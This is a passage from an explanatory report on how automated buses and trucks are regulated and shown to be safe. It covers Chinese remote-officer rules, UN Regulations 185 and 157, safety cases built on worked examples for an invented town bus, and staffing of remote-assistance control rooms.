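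The 2023 text is still a trial version. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, translated it in October 2025 and had found no final version by then. More recent changes have come mostly from cities and provinces. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists the main ones from May to 20 November 2026, and none of them replaces the ministry's guidelines. The compiler used language models to draw up the list and warns readers to check the official texts, but each entry names the document it describes.

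Several of these local rules keep the ministry's ratio or tighten it. Shanghai's measures for test and demonstration vehicles, in effect since 30 October 2026, require one remote officer per vehicle, or one for every three vehicles with approval. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, requires at least one for every three. Chongqing's law, in force since 1 November, provides for a remote officer to take over a vehicle through a cloud platform. Yantai has its own rules for low-speed level 4 vehicles, which cover driverless shuttles and remote safety officers, so small shuttles there may have a legal way to run without staff on board that full-size buses lack.

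Shanghai also requires the company to get somebody to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. This is easier on a fixed route. If staff can travel at 20 km/h through traffic, they cover 5 km in that time, so one team in the middle of a 10 km bus line can reach either end. A robotaxi company would have to spread teams across the whole city.

China's parliament published a draft revision of the national road traffic law in August 2026, with nine articles on automated vehicles. Until parliament passes a new law or the ministry revises its guidelines, a Chinese bus company has little reason to expect to spend less on drivers. If the new buses in Guangzhou run under the guidelines, each one has a safety officer on board.

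The guidelines apply only to roads open to public traffic, so they don't cover a fenced container yard. A port can therefore replace its truck drivers, while a bus company on an equally enclosed public route has to keep an officer on every bus. Part of Chinese ports' lead over Chinese buses may come from the law rather than the difficulty of the driving.

### What the new UN regulation will change

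The UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026, because two groups of countries approve vehicles in different ways. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, lawyers at a Canadian firm, explain the difference in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which each decide whether and how to turn it into national law.

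Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, which is consistent with the January start reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

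The regulation will cover buses and lorries as well as cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer declares the ODD and has to show that the system is safe within it, relying more on an argument that the authority examines than on a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests. Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick Manufacturing Group, calls the approach "use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A bus designed for a single line will go through the same procedure as a car designed for every motorway in Europe.

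According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must still report any operation outside the ODD after approval, along with collisions and emergency manoeuvres, and it must be possible to shut the system down remotely and keep it off until somebody authorises its return. If a bus left its route, the manufacturer would therefore have to report it to the authority even if nothing else went wrong.

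Two other changes will help bus makers. A manufacturer whose automated system is approved in one participating country will not need to have it approved again in the others. The forum also revised about 90 older regulations to remove obstacles such as the assumption that every vehicle has a steering wheel. A Council of the European Union paper on the June vote lists Regulation 107, on the construction of buses, among those up for change.

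Small shuttles may still not fit the rules. The experts who screened the old regulations concluded that urban shuttles might need their own vehicle category in future (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The consortium at Milton Park had already run into a similar problem with the British rules.

UN News describes the aim as preventing fragmented national approaches, but national rules will still differ on the points that matter most to a bus operator. Regulation 185 will not determine which streets are open to automated buses, who licenses the operator, or whether a bus needs an officer on board. The motoring federation FIA warned against reading the vote as proof that the technology works. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director calls the regulations a beginning, which countries will have to refine. Seven parties, including the EU, China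 and the United States, started that work in November 2026 by proposing a new round of amendments, with first drafts due by January 2028.

### Level 3: restricting the road type instead of the route

Level 3 cars also have a restricted ODD, but it is defined by road type and speed rather than by an area on a city map. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. The driver may activate them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, so in practice the system worked in motorway traffic jams. Regulators approve the vehicle type, and the car may then use the system on any suitable road where national law permits it.

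These restrictions remove the hazards of pedestrians, crossing traffic and oncoming vehicles, as a fenced site does. At up to 60 km/h, nearby vehicles also move at similar speeds. But the car shares the road with thousands of unfamiliar drivers, and it cannot rely on a control room to keep the next 200 metres clear.

The system keeps checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and alert, for example by watching eye and head movements. When it approaches a limit, such as the end of the motorway or a stretch of roadworks, it uses lights and sounds to tell the driver to take over (a transition demand), and intensifies the warning within four seconds. The driver takes over by steering, braking or switching the system off. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre ten seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no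 more than 4 metres per second squared. It can brake harder at any point to avoid an imminent crash, and it must not wait ten seconds if a severe failure makes that unsafe.

The distance that a car covers during this process grows quickly with speed. The formula for the stopping distance applies, with a delay of ten seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared:

| Speed | During the ten seconds | While braking | Total |
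|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The car may slow down during the ten seconds, so these are upper estimates. They still show why the drafters began with traffic jams. At 60 km/h the system has to drive without help for about 200 metres in slow traffic, but at 130 km/h it has to do so for half a kilometre and may then stop in a lane where lorries are travelling at 80 km/h. The UN extended the regulation to heavy vehicles, including buses and coaches, and amended it in 2022 to allow lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h. The Council's paper lists Regulation 157 for a further change in June 2026.

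On a city street the ten seconds are harder to provide. The invented bus covers 111 metres in that time at 40 km/h, and it may pass a junction, a pedestrian crossing and a stop on the way. The driver could be looking away until the end of the ten seconds, so the bus must handle all of these itself. If it detects roadworks 80 metres ahead, it would reach them in about seven seconds, so it has to start braking without waiting for the driver to respond. A level 3 bus on a high street would therefore need nearly all the abilities of a level 4 bus.

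### Which cars have it?

Few private buyers have been able to choose a level 3 car. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a level 3 system in Japan from March 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 at up to 60 km/h, and in 2025 raised the limit to 95 km/h for cars following another vehicle in the right-hand lane. Drive Pilot could not be used in tunnels or roadworks. BMW followed in 2024 with the traffic-jam system described earlier. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot when it revised the S-Class, because demand was low and development was expensive. Stellantis had already shelved its level 3 system in 2025.

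The business case was weak because the ODD was narrow. A buyer paid several thousand euros for a system that worked in motorway jams, while cheaper level 2 systems steered on far more roads as long as the driver kept watching. A narrow ODD can make a system easier to approve but leave it with too few hours of use to pay for itself, which is also a risk for a shuttle that runs 600 metres.

China is introducing level 3 by approving specific cars for specific roads. The government approved two models in December 2025, and Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, describes the approvals as conditional. A Changan saloon may drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h on listed expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox saloon may do so at up to 80 km/h on listed expressways in Beijing. This resembles a bus permit, because the cars may drive themselves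 only on roads that the authorities have listed.

The conditions are also stricter than the term "level 3" suggests. China's pilot rules, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and three other ministries, allow only approved companies to use the cars. Each car needs at least 5 million yuan of accident insurance, and a digital fence or other technical measure must prevent the system from being switched on outside the permitted roads. A safety officer with at least three years of driving experience must sit in the driver's seat and monitor the vehicle and its surroundings while the system drives, although SAE's definition of level 3 frees the person in that seat from this monitoring.

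Authorities can suspend an automated system in more than one car if its record is poor. If the system is at least equally responsible for two crashes, or causes three serious traffic offences, the police can report it to the city. If the city's investigation confirms a hazard, every vehicle with the same model and version of the system has to stop using it until the maker has fixed the fault. A model leaves the pilot if its automated system is mainly responsible for a crash that kills one person or seriously injures three.

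Other manufacturers are preparing to join. Volkswagen received a permit in October 2026 to test level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei and aims to have the technology ready in 2027, but the permit does not allow it to sell them, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026). From 1 July 2027, a mandatory national standard will apply to level 3 and level 4 systems in passenger and freight vehicles, and it will also cover remote assistance, according to TechNode. Makers of level 3 cars will have to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, as Regulation 157 already requires.

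### Why operators skip level 3

Level 3 lets a private driver do something else in a traffic jam, but a bus company gains nothing if its driver can read e-mails. A bus that runs 16 hours a day, seven days a week, needs a driver for 112 hours a week, or about three full-time drivers. The company would still need all three with a level 3 system, whereas with a level 4 system and one remote officer for every three buses, it would need the equivalent of about one full-time employee for that bus.

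A level 3 system could still make a driver's shift less tiring or prevent some crashes. A good level 2 system provides much of the same benefit at a lower price and without the ten-second handover. A city bus driver also has to watch the doors and passengers at every stop, and so would have few stretches long enough for a real rest.

Level 3 has little use on a closed site, mainly because level 4 is not much harder to achieve there. A truck behind a fence can usually just stop where it is. A safe stop is difficult on a motorway at 130 km/h, which is why carmakers rely on the driver to take over. A port whose system is good enough for level 3 therefore has little reason to keep paying for a driver.

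Airports do use level 3, but as a stage on the way to level 4, as in Dubai and Fukuoka.

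## How does an operator show that one route is safe enough?

Before an authority lets a bus or truck run without a driver, the operator has to convince it that the vehicle is safe where it will run. Operators usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated ODD. Nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms had safety cases long before automated vehicles did.

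A safety case includes an argument that connects the evidence to a claim, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) treats that argument as a separate piece of work. For example, an engineer may claim that a bus stops for anyone on the crossing outside a school, and offer as evidence a record of 500 test runs in which it did. The argument is that those runs justify the claim because they included children and adults, darkness and daylight, and people who turned back halfway. If nobody tested in the dark, the record is still accurate, but the argument fails for evening services.

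Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top and branches into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, which makes unsupported claims easy to see. But *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cautions that the notation presents an argument without addressing the assurance process behind it, so a clear diagram can still contain a bad argument.

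### What do the standards cover?

Suppose the hypothetical town bus runs a red light. If its camera had lost power, ISO 26262 applies, because it covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems. If low sun dazzled a camera that was working as designed, ISO 21448 applies, because it covers harm that occurs without any such fault. If depot staff had not cleaned the lens for a month, the cause is how the company runs the service, which belongs in the broader safety case that UL 4600 requires.

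Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters, and how hard it is for someone to keep control. A hazard with the worst score on all three, as in an example in MLIT's July 2025 handbook, must meet the strictest requirements, known as ASIL D. A steering failure on a bus with no driver would get that score because nobody is there to correct it. The standard's usual target for ASIL D is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Thirty town buses together drive about 72,000 hours a year, so at that rate they would have such a failure less than once in about 1,400 years.

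ISO 21448 has no such table of scores, because it covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Engineers look for conditions that make a working system behave badly, then improve the system or narrow the ODD. For the dazzled camera, they could have the traffic light send its colour by radio, or cancel the service during the half-hour when the sun is behind the signal. They also have to search for hazardous conditions that nobody knows about yet, which is much harder.

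The American safety organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, including maintenance, passengers and changes after launch. It does not prescribe particular tests or set an acceptable crash rate, so two companies can follow it and aim for different levels of safety.

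### How safe is safe enough?

Regulators use at least three standards to judge the main claim. British trials have typically had to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. In its 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the British government expected the UN regulation then in preparation to require a system "free from unreasonable risk". Japan's 2024 guideline refers to the benchmark in UN Regulation 157, a competent and careful human driver.

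A requirement to match a careful driver can lead to different decisions from a requirement to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a town bus already causes fewer injuries than careful drivers do, and a cheap roadside sensor would halve the remaining risk. The operator could leave the sensor out under the first requirement but would have to buy it under the second.

A careful driver is also hard to define. To find out what the law expects of a careful driver, a Japanese government project studied 85 court judgments on traffic accidents, according to MLIT's handbook. They included 32 about turning across traffic at signals and 24 about driving beside pedestrians, but only two about passengers who fell inside a bus. These judgments therefore give much more guidance on avoiding collisions than on braking while passengers are standing.

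### A safety case for the invented town bus

The main claim for the town bus is that the service is at least as safe as it would be with a competent, careful driver, as long as the bus stays within its ODD. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers have listed every scenario on the route, and the bus handles each one | They combined every place on the route with every manoeuvre and every kind of road user | Scenario list, test results, log of the trial | An incident that matches nothing on the list |
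| The bus knows when it is outside its ODD | A sensor or a named person watches each limit | Tests with snow, cones and unlit streets | The bus drives on into roadworks |
| The bus stops safely after a fault | Each critical part has a backup, or the bus can stop without it | Tests in which staff unplug sensors and cut the power | One fault that disables both the brakes and their backup |
| Passengers are safe inside | The bus brakes gently, and the doors detect people and bags | Braking and door tests, record of falls | A passenger falls during normal braking |
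| The company controls operations and updates | Nobody changes the bus, map or timetable without a review | Training, inspection and software records | A bus runs with software that nobody approved |

The first claim involves the most work. MLIT's handbook tells developers to combine the road layout, the bus's manoeuvre and the other road users, then add weather and unusual events. If the 5 km route has 40 distinct places, each with three possible manoeuvres and six kinds of road user, there are 720 combinations. Repeating each one in dry daylight, rain, darkness and light snow raises the number to 2,880. Many are impossible or nearly identical, and the handbook tells developers to select the most severe of the rest.

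### A child behind a parked van

In one scenario from the list, a van is parked at the kerb and a child steps into the road from in front of it. The van hides the child until the bus is 8 metres away.

The engineers can't accept this scenario just because it is rare. In the handbook's example of a risk matrix, a fatal outcome scores at least 4 out of 5 even if it almost never happens, and developers normally have to eliminate risks that score 4 or 5. They therefore have to make the collision avoidable or much less severe, and the simplest way is to lower the vehicle's speed.

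From 20 km/h the bus could only just stop in time, so the engineers set the limit at 18 km/h, from which it stops in 6.8 metres. But the ODD includes light snow. If the bus can brake at only 0.2 g on snow, instead of 0.3 g, it needs 8.9 metres to stop from 18 km/h and hits the child. On snowy days the limit must be 15 km/h, from which it stops in 6.5 metres.

These limits slow the bus down. If it drops from 40 to 18 km/h for 30 metres at each van, braking and accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, it loses nearly 7 seconds each time. Ten vans along the route add more than a minute to each run.

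To test the response, staff on a closed track pull a child-sized dummy out from in front of a real van as the bus approaches. They vary the dummy's speed and clothing, as well as the lighting and rain. Suppose the bus stops in time in all 300 runs. By the 3/n rule, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails to stop in time in less than 1% of cases.

To work out the remaining risk, they need to know how often the scenario occurs. Suppose a child steps out at the critical moment once in every 50,000 times a bus passes a van, and half of the failures injure the child. With ten vans on the route, the bus passes a van 73,000 times a year. The upper limit on the risk is then

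73,000 × 1/50,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0073 injuries a year,

or 0.2 per million kilometres. If human drivers have 0.3 injury crashes per million kilometres on this route, this scenario alone could use up two-thirds of the allowance. The bus has passed every test, but 300 tests are too few to support the claim.

The engineers could run 3,000 tests, most of them in simulation. If none failed and the simulated bus behaved like the real one did on the track, the limit would fall to 0.02 per million kilometres. The council could also ban parking on the route, which would remove most of the risk without further tests.

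### What does Japan ask applicants to file?

Japan's 2024 guideline from MLIT lists what an applicant for level 4 approval has to explain. The applicant first explains what the vehicle can do and where responsibility passes from the system to staff on board or in a control room. The applicant must also cover situations that an automated system may be unable to judge, such as a police officer directing traffic, and explain how the vehicle responds to ambulances and fire engines. Hitachi's bus, for example, has a microphone for detecting emergency vehicles.

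The applicant must also keep a record of earlier driving, including every manual intervention, exit from the ODD and minimal risk manoeuvre. If these events were frequent, the applicant has to show what it changed and whether the change worked. MLIT advises the developer and the bus operator to agree on how many interventions are acceptable, and on how they will keep the service safe until interventions fall to that level.

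MLIT's handbook suggests recording details of each intervention, such as the time, weather, road surface, glare, type of junction, and whether there was a stop or crossing nearby. Staff also note what the bus and other road users were doing, which control the driver used and why, and how far the driver then drove by hand. With these details, engineers can see whether the interventions cluster, for example at one junction on sunny evenings. According to the handbook, there should be no interventions by the end of the trial on the section that will become level 4. Safety staff stepped in quite often on the minibus at Milton Park, so it would have been far from ready by this standard.

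The largest part of the file is the scenarios, each with a response and a test. For the town bus, the entries might look like this:

| Group | Scenario | Response | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | An oncoming car hides a motorcycle while the bus waits to turn across the lane | Wait until the lane is in full view | Stage the turn on a track with a motorcycle |
| Outside the ODD | Snowfall cuts visibility below 500 metres | Drive slowly to the next stop and wait | Replay sensor recordings of snowfall, then test in real snow |
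| Fault | The front lidar stops sending data | Brake to a stop using the other sensors | Unplug the lidar while the bus is moving |

For scenarios inside the ODD, the applicant also has to justify the vehicle's response. For scenarios outside it, the applicant has to explain how the vehicle detects that it has left the ODD. For faults, the applicant has to consider each part that could fail. MLIT's 2025 edition groups the scenarios differently.

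Scenarios can involve risks other than a crash. In the handbook's example of a turn across traffic, one risk is that the bus cannot read the signal against low sun and blocks the junction. MLIT also requires applicants to show that the vehicle uses minimal risk manoeuvres only in an emergency and as little as possible, because the rule that an automated vehicle must not endanger other traffic does not apply during them. Without this requirement, a developer could avoid every difficult scenario by having the bus stop in the road.

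Reviews of these applications used to take about 11 months, and the government wants to cut this to two. Operators who apply again will not have to repeat information they already filed. This will help towns, but reviewers will also rely more on their earlier conclusions.

### Who checks the case, and who can read it?

*PAS 1881:2020*, from the British standards body BSI, sets out what a safety case for a trial should contain and who owns it. Local authorities do not normally check the safety case. According to *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials*, guidance from the British transport research company TRL, they are not expected to review it in detail, and many probably lack the expertise.

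The government therefore tried independent reviews. Clark and colleagues report that the consortium at Milton Park learned in September 2020, nearly two years into the project, that outside experts would have to review its safety cases for the vehicle and for the operation before passengers could board. Few organisations could do this, and arranging the reviews became one of the two main causes of delay in preparing the service. The consortium's account describes how the reviews came about but does not include the safety cases.

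The Scottish bus project also planned an independent audit before carrying the public. According to CAVForth's *safety testing*, the auditors were to examine the methods, the test plan and the test results. The announcement doesn't include the auditors' findings.

Some developers of automated cars have published more. TRL's *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles* covers a trial in London. It claims that the trial reduces risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and relies on type-approved cars and a trained safety driver who is always on board. TRL makes nearly the same argument in another abridged case, for a trial of the developer StreetDrone's system. Both are reasonable arguments for a trial, but neither supports removing the driver, because the driver is the only response to most of the scenarios in which the system fails.

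The American truck developer Aurora has published an outline of its safety argument for vehicles with no driver. Its main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora supports this with claims that they drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. The claims about failing safely and improving continuously resemble the town bus's claims about faults and updates.

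Before driverless trucks began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for that route. The public outline gives the claims but little of the evidence, so outsiders can follow Aurora's reasoning but cannot check whether it is right. Despite the completed safety case, the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked within weeks of the launch for a person to sit in the driver's seat again. Aurora agreed, although it said the truck did not need one.

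### Scenarios nobody listed

The claim that the engineers have listed every scenario is the weakest in the town bus's safety case, because a single omission disproves it. The engineers can estimate how much they have missed from the trial log, using a statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. The chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of unusual events. If the log contains 200 unusual events and 12 kinds occurred only once, that chance is about 6%.

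This works only if later conditions resemble those in the trial. A log from April to September won't include the stalls of a Christmas market. The engineers might therefore replace the claim that they have found every scenario with a weaker one they can defend, that they have found the common scenarios and the bus responds safely to the rest without having to recognise them. Braking for any solid object on the road is such a response, and Schäfer and Cichon tested it with plain cubes on a railway track.

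MLIT's 2024 guideline contains similar safeguards. The vehicle must be able to detect and avoid a person lying on the road. Developers may rely on a bumper switch that stops the vehicle on contact, but they must say so. For obstacles too low for the sensors to detect, they can fit a guard in front of the tyres or have road staff clear the route.

### Has the route changed since approval?

A fixed route changes more slowly than a city, but it still changes. An overgrown hedge, a newly parked van or a shop sign can make an earlier test less reliable. MLIT warns in its handbook that a level 4 system that is safe in one area may not work in another with different features. A single street can develop similar differences over a few years.

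An operator can use the safety case to detect such changes. The town bus's case assumes that a child steps out at the critical moment once in 50,000 passes, so one bus should record about 1.5 such events a year. If it records five in the first year, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, since the chance of seeing that many would be under 2% if it were right. The engineers must then find out why and revise the case. UL 4600 calls such measurements safety performance indicators.

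Cameras on the bus could also look for changes in the road. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models, AI systems that process images and text, can recognise ODD conditions without special training. They collected 2,320 images of 232 conditions, such as road markings, surface damage and weather. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right condition in 73% of the images. They consider this too low for use on board, where a missed condition could let the bus drive on outside its ODD, but good enough for checking a route in advance with human oversight. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

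Passing the same spot 20 times a day doesn't reliably make up for a bus's recognition errors, because the attempts aren't independent. A model that fails to recognise a faded line at nine o'clock will probably fail again at ten, because the line looks much the same. If the attempts were independent, a model that misses the line 27% of the time would miss it five times in a row only about once in 700 cases, so the real rate is probably higher.

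On another set of street images, the same model found nearly all the labelled objects, but about three in ten of its reports were false alarms. A false alarm takes staff a minute when they review a list each evening, but on board it can make the bus stop in traffic for no reason, which Ünal and colleagues regard as a hazard in itself.

### Can the bus judge its own confidence?

A vehicle is either inside its ODD or outside it, but conditions usually get worse gradually. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a score that changes as the vehicle drives. They start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace it back to the events that lead to it. For each event, they list the conditions that make it more likely, such as fog, poor light, a wet surface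 or high speed. A probability model combines these conditions with what the developers know about the detector's training and testing. During driving, the model uses current measurements to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

A bus could slow down when the score falls, and stop if it falls further. But the example is a car that parks itself, so the method has not yet been shown to work on a bus route. The researchers also used simulated runs to adjust the limits of the ODD automatically, with strange results. Under the published rules, a car driving at over 57 km/h in heavy rain is inside its ODD if visibility is 2 km but outside it if visibility is 3 km. Seeing further cannot make driving more dangerous, so the rule probably reflects a gap in the simulated data. An engineer has to check such limits before a vehicle uses them.

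Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole ODD from recorded conditions instead of asking experts to write it. Each recorded condition that belongs in the ODD gets a bell-shaped zone around it. A new condition receives a score from each zone, between 0 and 1, and the method combines them:

combined score = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × …

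Suppose the town bus has driven well in rain of 4 and 6 mm an hour, and the zone around each value has a width (standard deviation) of 1 mm an hour. Rain of 5 mm an hour scores 0.61 from each zone and 0.85 when the two are combined. Rain of 9 mm an hour scores about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the bus may drive in rain of 5 mm an hour but not 9. If engineers know that some condition is unsafe, the method shrinks the nearby zones until that condition falls outside.

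This method suits a fixed route, where a bus soon collects data on most of the conditions it will meet. But a high score only shows that conditions resemble earlier ones in the respects measured. If the data include rain and speed but not street markets, market day looks like any other day. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and an aviation problem, not on road vehicles.

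### Evidence gathered with a driver on board

Most operators collect their evidence while a safety driver is on board, as Stagecoach did on the Scottish route. This protects passengers, but it makes the record hard to interpret, because a crash-free year may reflect the drivers' skill.

Engineers can replay each intervention in a simulator to estimate what the bus would have done if the driver had not intervened. Suppose the town bus drives 36,500 km in a year without a crash, and its drivers intervene 73 times. The bus stops by itself in 60 of the replays, gets stuck in 12, and hits a cyclist in one. That is about 27 collisions per million kilometres, roughly ninety times the assumed human rate of injury crashes. One simulated collision is weak evidence, and the real cyclist might have swerved, but the crash-free record no longer looks reassuring.

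Each of the 12 cases in which the bus gets stuck delays it by a few seconds with a driver on board, but without one the bus needs help from a control room or a person on the street. The safety case must also cover what happens if the link to the control room fails, which no trial with a driver in the seat has fully tested.

### Software updates

A software update can invalidate evidence that took years to collect. Japanese law requires the transport minister's permission to change automated driving software over a data connection if the change could make the vehicle break the safety rules. Developers must also guard against faulty or malicious updates.

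The engineers first need to know which claims an update affects. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes building the safety argument while designing the system. The engineers then know which requirement each part of the argument depends on. *A Scalable Framework* reports a shift from writing the safety case at the end of development to extending it throughout the system's life. If the town bus gets a better pedestrian detector, for example, its engineers have to repeat the tests with the child and the van, but they can keep the results of the brake tests.

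The driving record is harder to carry over to a new software version. To show a rate below one injury crash per million kilometres, the buses need to drive 3 million kilometres without an injury crash. Thirty buses that get four software updates a year drive only about 270,000 km on each version. If a regulator accepted only kilometres driven with the current version, the fleet would never reach 3 million.

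The operator could feed recorded trips into the new software and check whether it makes the same decisions or better ones. But if the new version would have braked earlier, the operator cannot tell from the recording whether the car behind would have stopped in time. The operator can reduce this risk by first running the update on a single bus with a safety driver.

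## Who helps the vehicle when there is no driver on board?

When a bus company takes the driver off a bus, part of the driver's work moves to a control room. Someone there may watch the street, speak to passengers, approve a manoeuvre or, in a few systems, steer the vehicle. What this person can do determines how fast the data connection must be and how many buses they can look after.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

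| | Remote monitoring | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Watches pictures and alarms, talks to passengers, sends help | Answers a question or approves a path | Steers, brakes and accelerates |
| Who brakes for a pedestrian | The vehicle | The vehicle | The person |
| Delay the work tolerates | Seconds | Seconds, if the vehicle is standing still | A fraction of a second |

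Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's commands take time to reach the vehicle. If each delay is 150 milliseconds, a bus at 40 km/h travels 3.3 metres further before it starts to brake, on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts. The same delay does not matter if the bus is stopped behind a parked van and its own software controls when it moves.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compared typical one-way delays at American companies that run driverless vehicles. They ranged from 100 milliseconds at May Mobility, which runs shuttles, to 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the control room at Motional, a robotaxi company. The report cites research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

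Few companies drive their vehicles remotely. The truck developer Aurora (2026) told the senator that its staff can only give advice and that its trucks have no function for remote control. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, the car travels only 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has a tool that moves a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

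### One request from start to finish

Suppose a town bus comes up behind a delivery van blocking its lane and has to cross the centre line to pass.

1. The bus stops about 10 metres behind the van, which leaves room to pull out. It waits 20 seconds in case the van drives off.
2. It sends a request to the control room with live video, its position and a proposed path around the van.
3. Software assigns the request to a free operator, who looks at the pictures from all sides. Is someone unloading the van? Is a cyclist coming up from behind?
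4. The operator can approve the path, draw a different one, tell the bus to wait, or send a colleague to the street.
5. After the approval, the bus checks the oncoming lane with its own sensors and waits for a gap. It then passes at 10 km/h and returns to its lane.
6. The system stores the video, the operator's answer and the times.

The whole exchange might take two minutes, mostly with the bus waiting for a gap. The operator's approval permits the manoeuvre but doesn't start it, so if a car appears between steps 4 and 5, the bus stays where it is.

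Requests like this can lead to software improvements. At Motional, about 90% of remote requests in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, the share fell to about 6%. Motional gives only the shares, so the total number of requests may not have fallen.

### Who does this work now?

Tampere's remote staff can watch and intervene, but Tamminen does not say whether they can do more than stop the bus and talk to passengers.

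Stavanger's arrangement is closer to the van example. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the bus needs the control room's permission to change lanes or overtake. Operators watch live camera pictures over a 5G network, using software from the Norwegian company Applied Autonomy, and help when the bus sends a request. Since Stavanger has only one such bus, the control room can't reduce staffing there yet.

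Other small services, such as Eiheiji's carts and Haneda's tractors, rely on somebody nearby who can go out to a stuck vehicle.

A Chinese draft standard for the remote safety officers of driverless taxis describes a more demanding job. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025) wrote it with several robotaxi companies. Before a shift, the officer takes an alcohol test and checks the console, the network and each car. During the shift, the officer watches the cars and their surroundings. If something goes wrong, the officer reports it and, depending on how serious it is, takes over the car, pulls it over or works with staff on the street. The officer may leave only after the operations centre confirms the final checks.

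Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously. They wait in a pool, and software sends them requests from any car in the fleet. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before an agent answers. The agents also do simpler jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. A specialised team deals with collisions and the police. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

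### How many operators do thirty buses need?

If each of thirty town buses sends one two-minute request an hour, a single operator would be busy for the full 60 minutes. With one operator for every three buses, the ratio that China requires for driverless taxis, ten operators would each be busy 10% of the time.

Random gaps and clusters in the requests also affect waiting. The third column below uses a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges to calculate the share of callers who have to wait. The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently and vary in length around two minutes. The last column shows what happens if a brief mobile network failure stops all thirty buses and they all request permission to restart at once.

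| Operators | Time each spends on requests | Requests that have to wait | Wait for the last bus if all 30 ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Nearly all, in a growing queue | 58 minutes |
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 3 | 28 minutes |
| 3 | 33% | 1 in 11 | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 10% | Almost none | 4 minutes |

Three operators are enough on an ordinary day, and another seven would be useful only when many buses need help at once. If each post has to be filled for 112 hours a week, thirty drivers' posts take about 84 full-time employees, ten operators' posts take 28, and three take about 8. The company's savings therefore depend heavily on how it plans for rare events that affect the whole fleet. It also needs people who can reach a stranded bus, whom the table does not include.

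Waymo has far fewer staff per car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, although not every car is on the road at once. The fleet makes about 2,400 paid trips an hour on average, so agents working without pause could spend 1.8 minutes on each trip. The actual time is lower by an unknown amount. Since the fleet drives about 16 km per paid trip, the upper limit is close to the invented bus's two minutes every 15 km.

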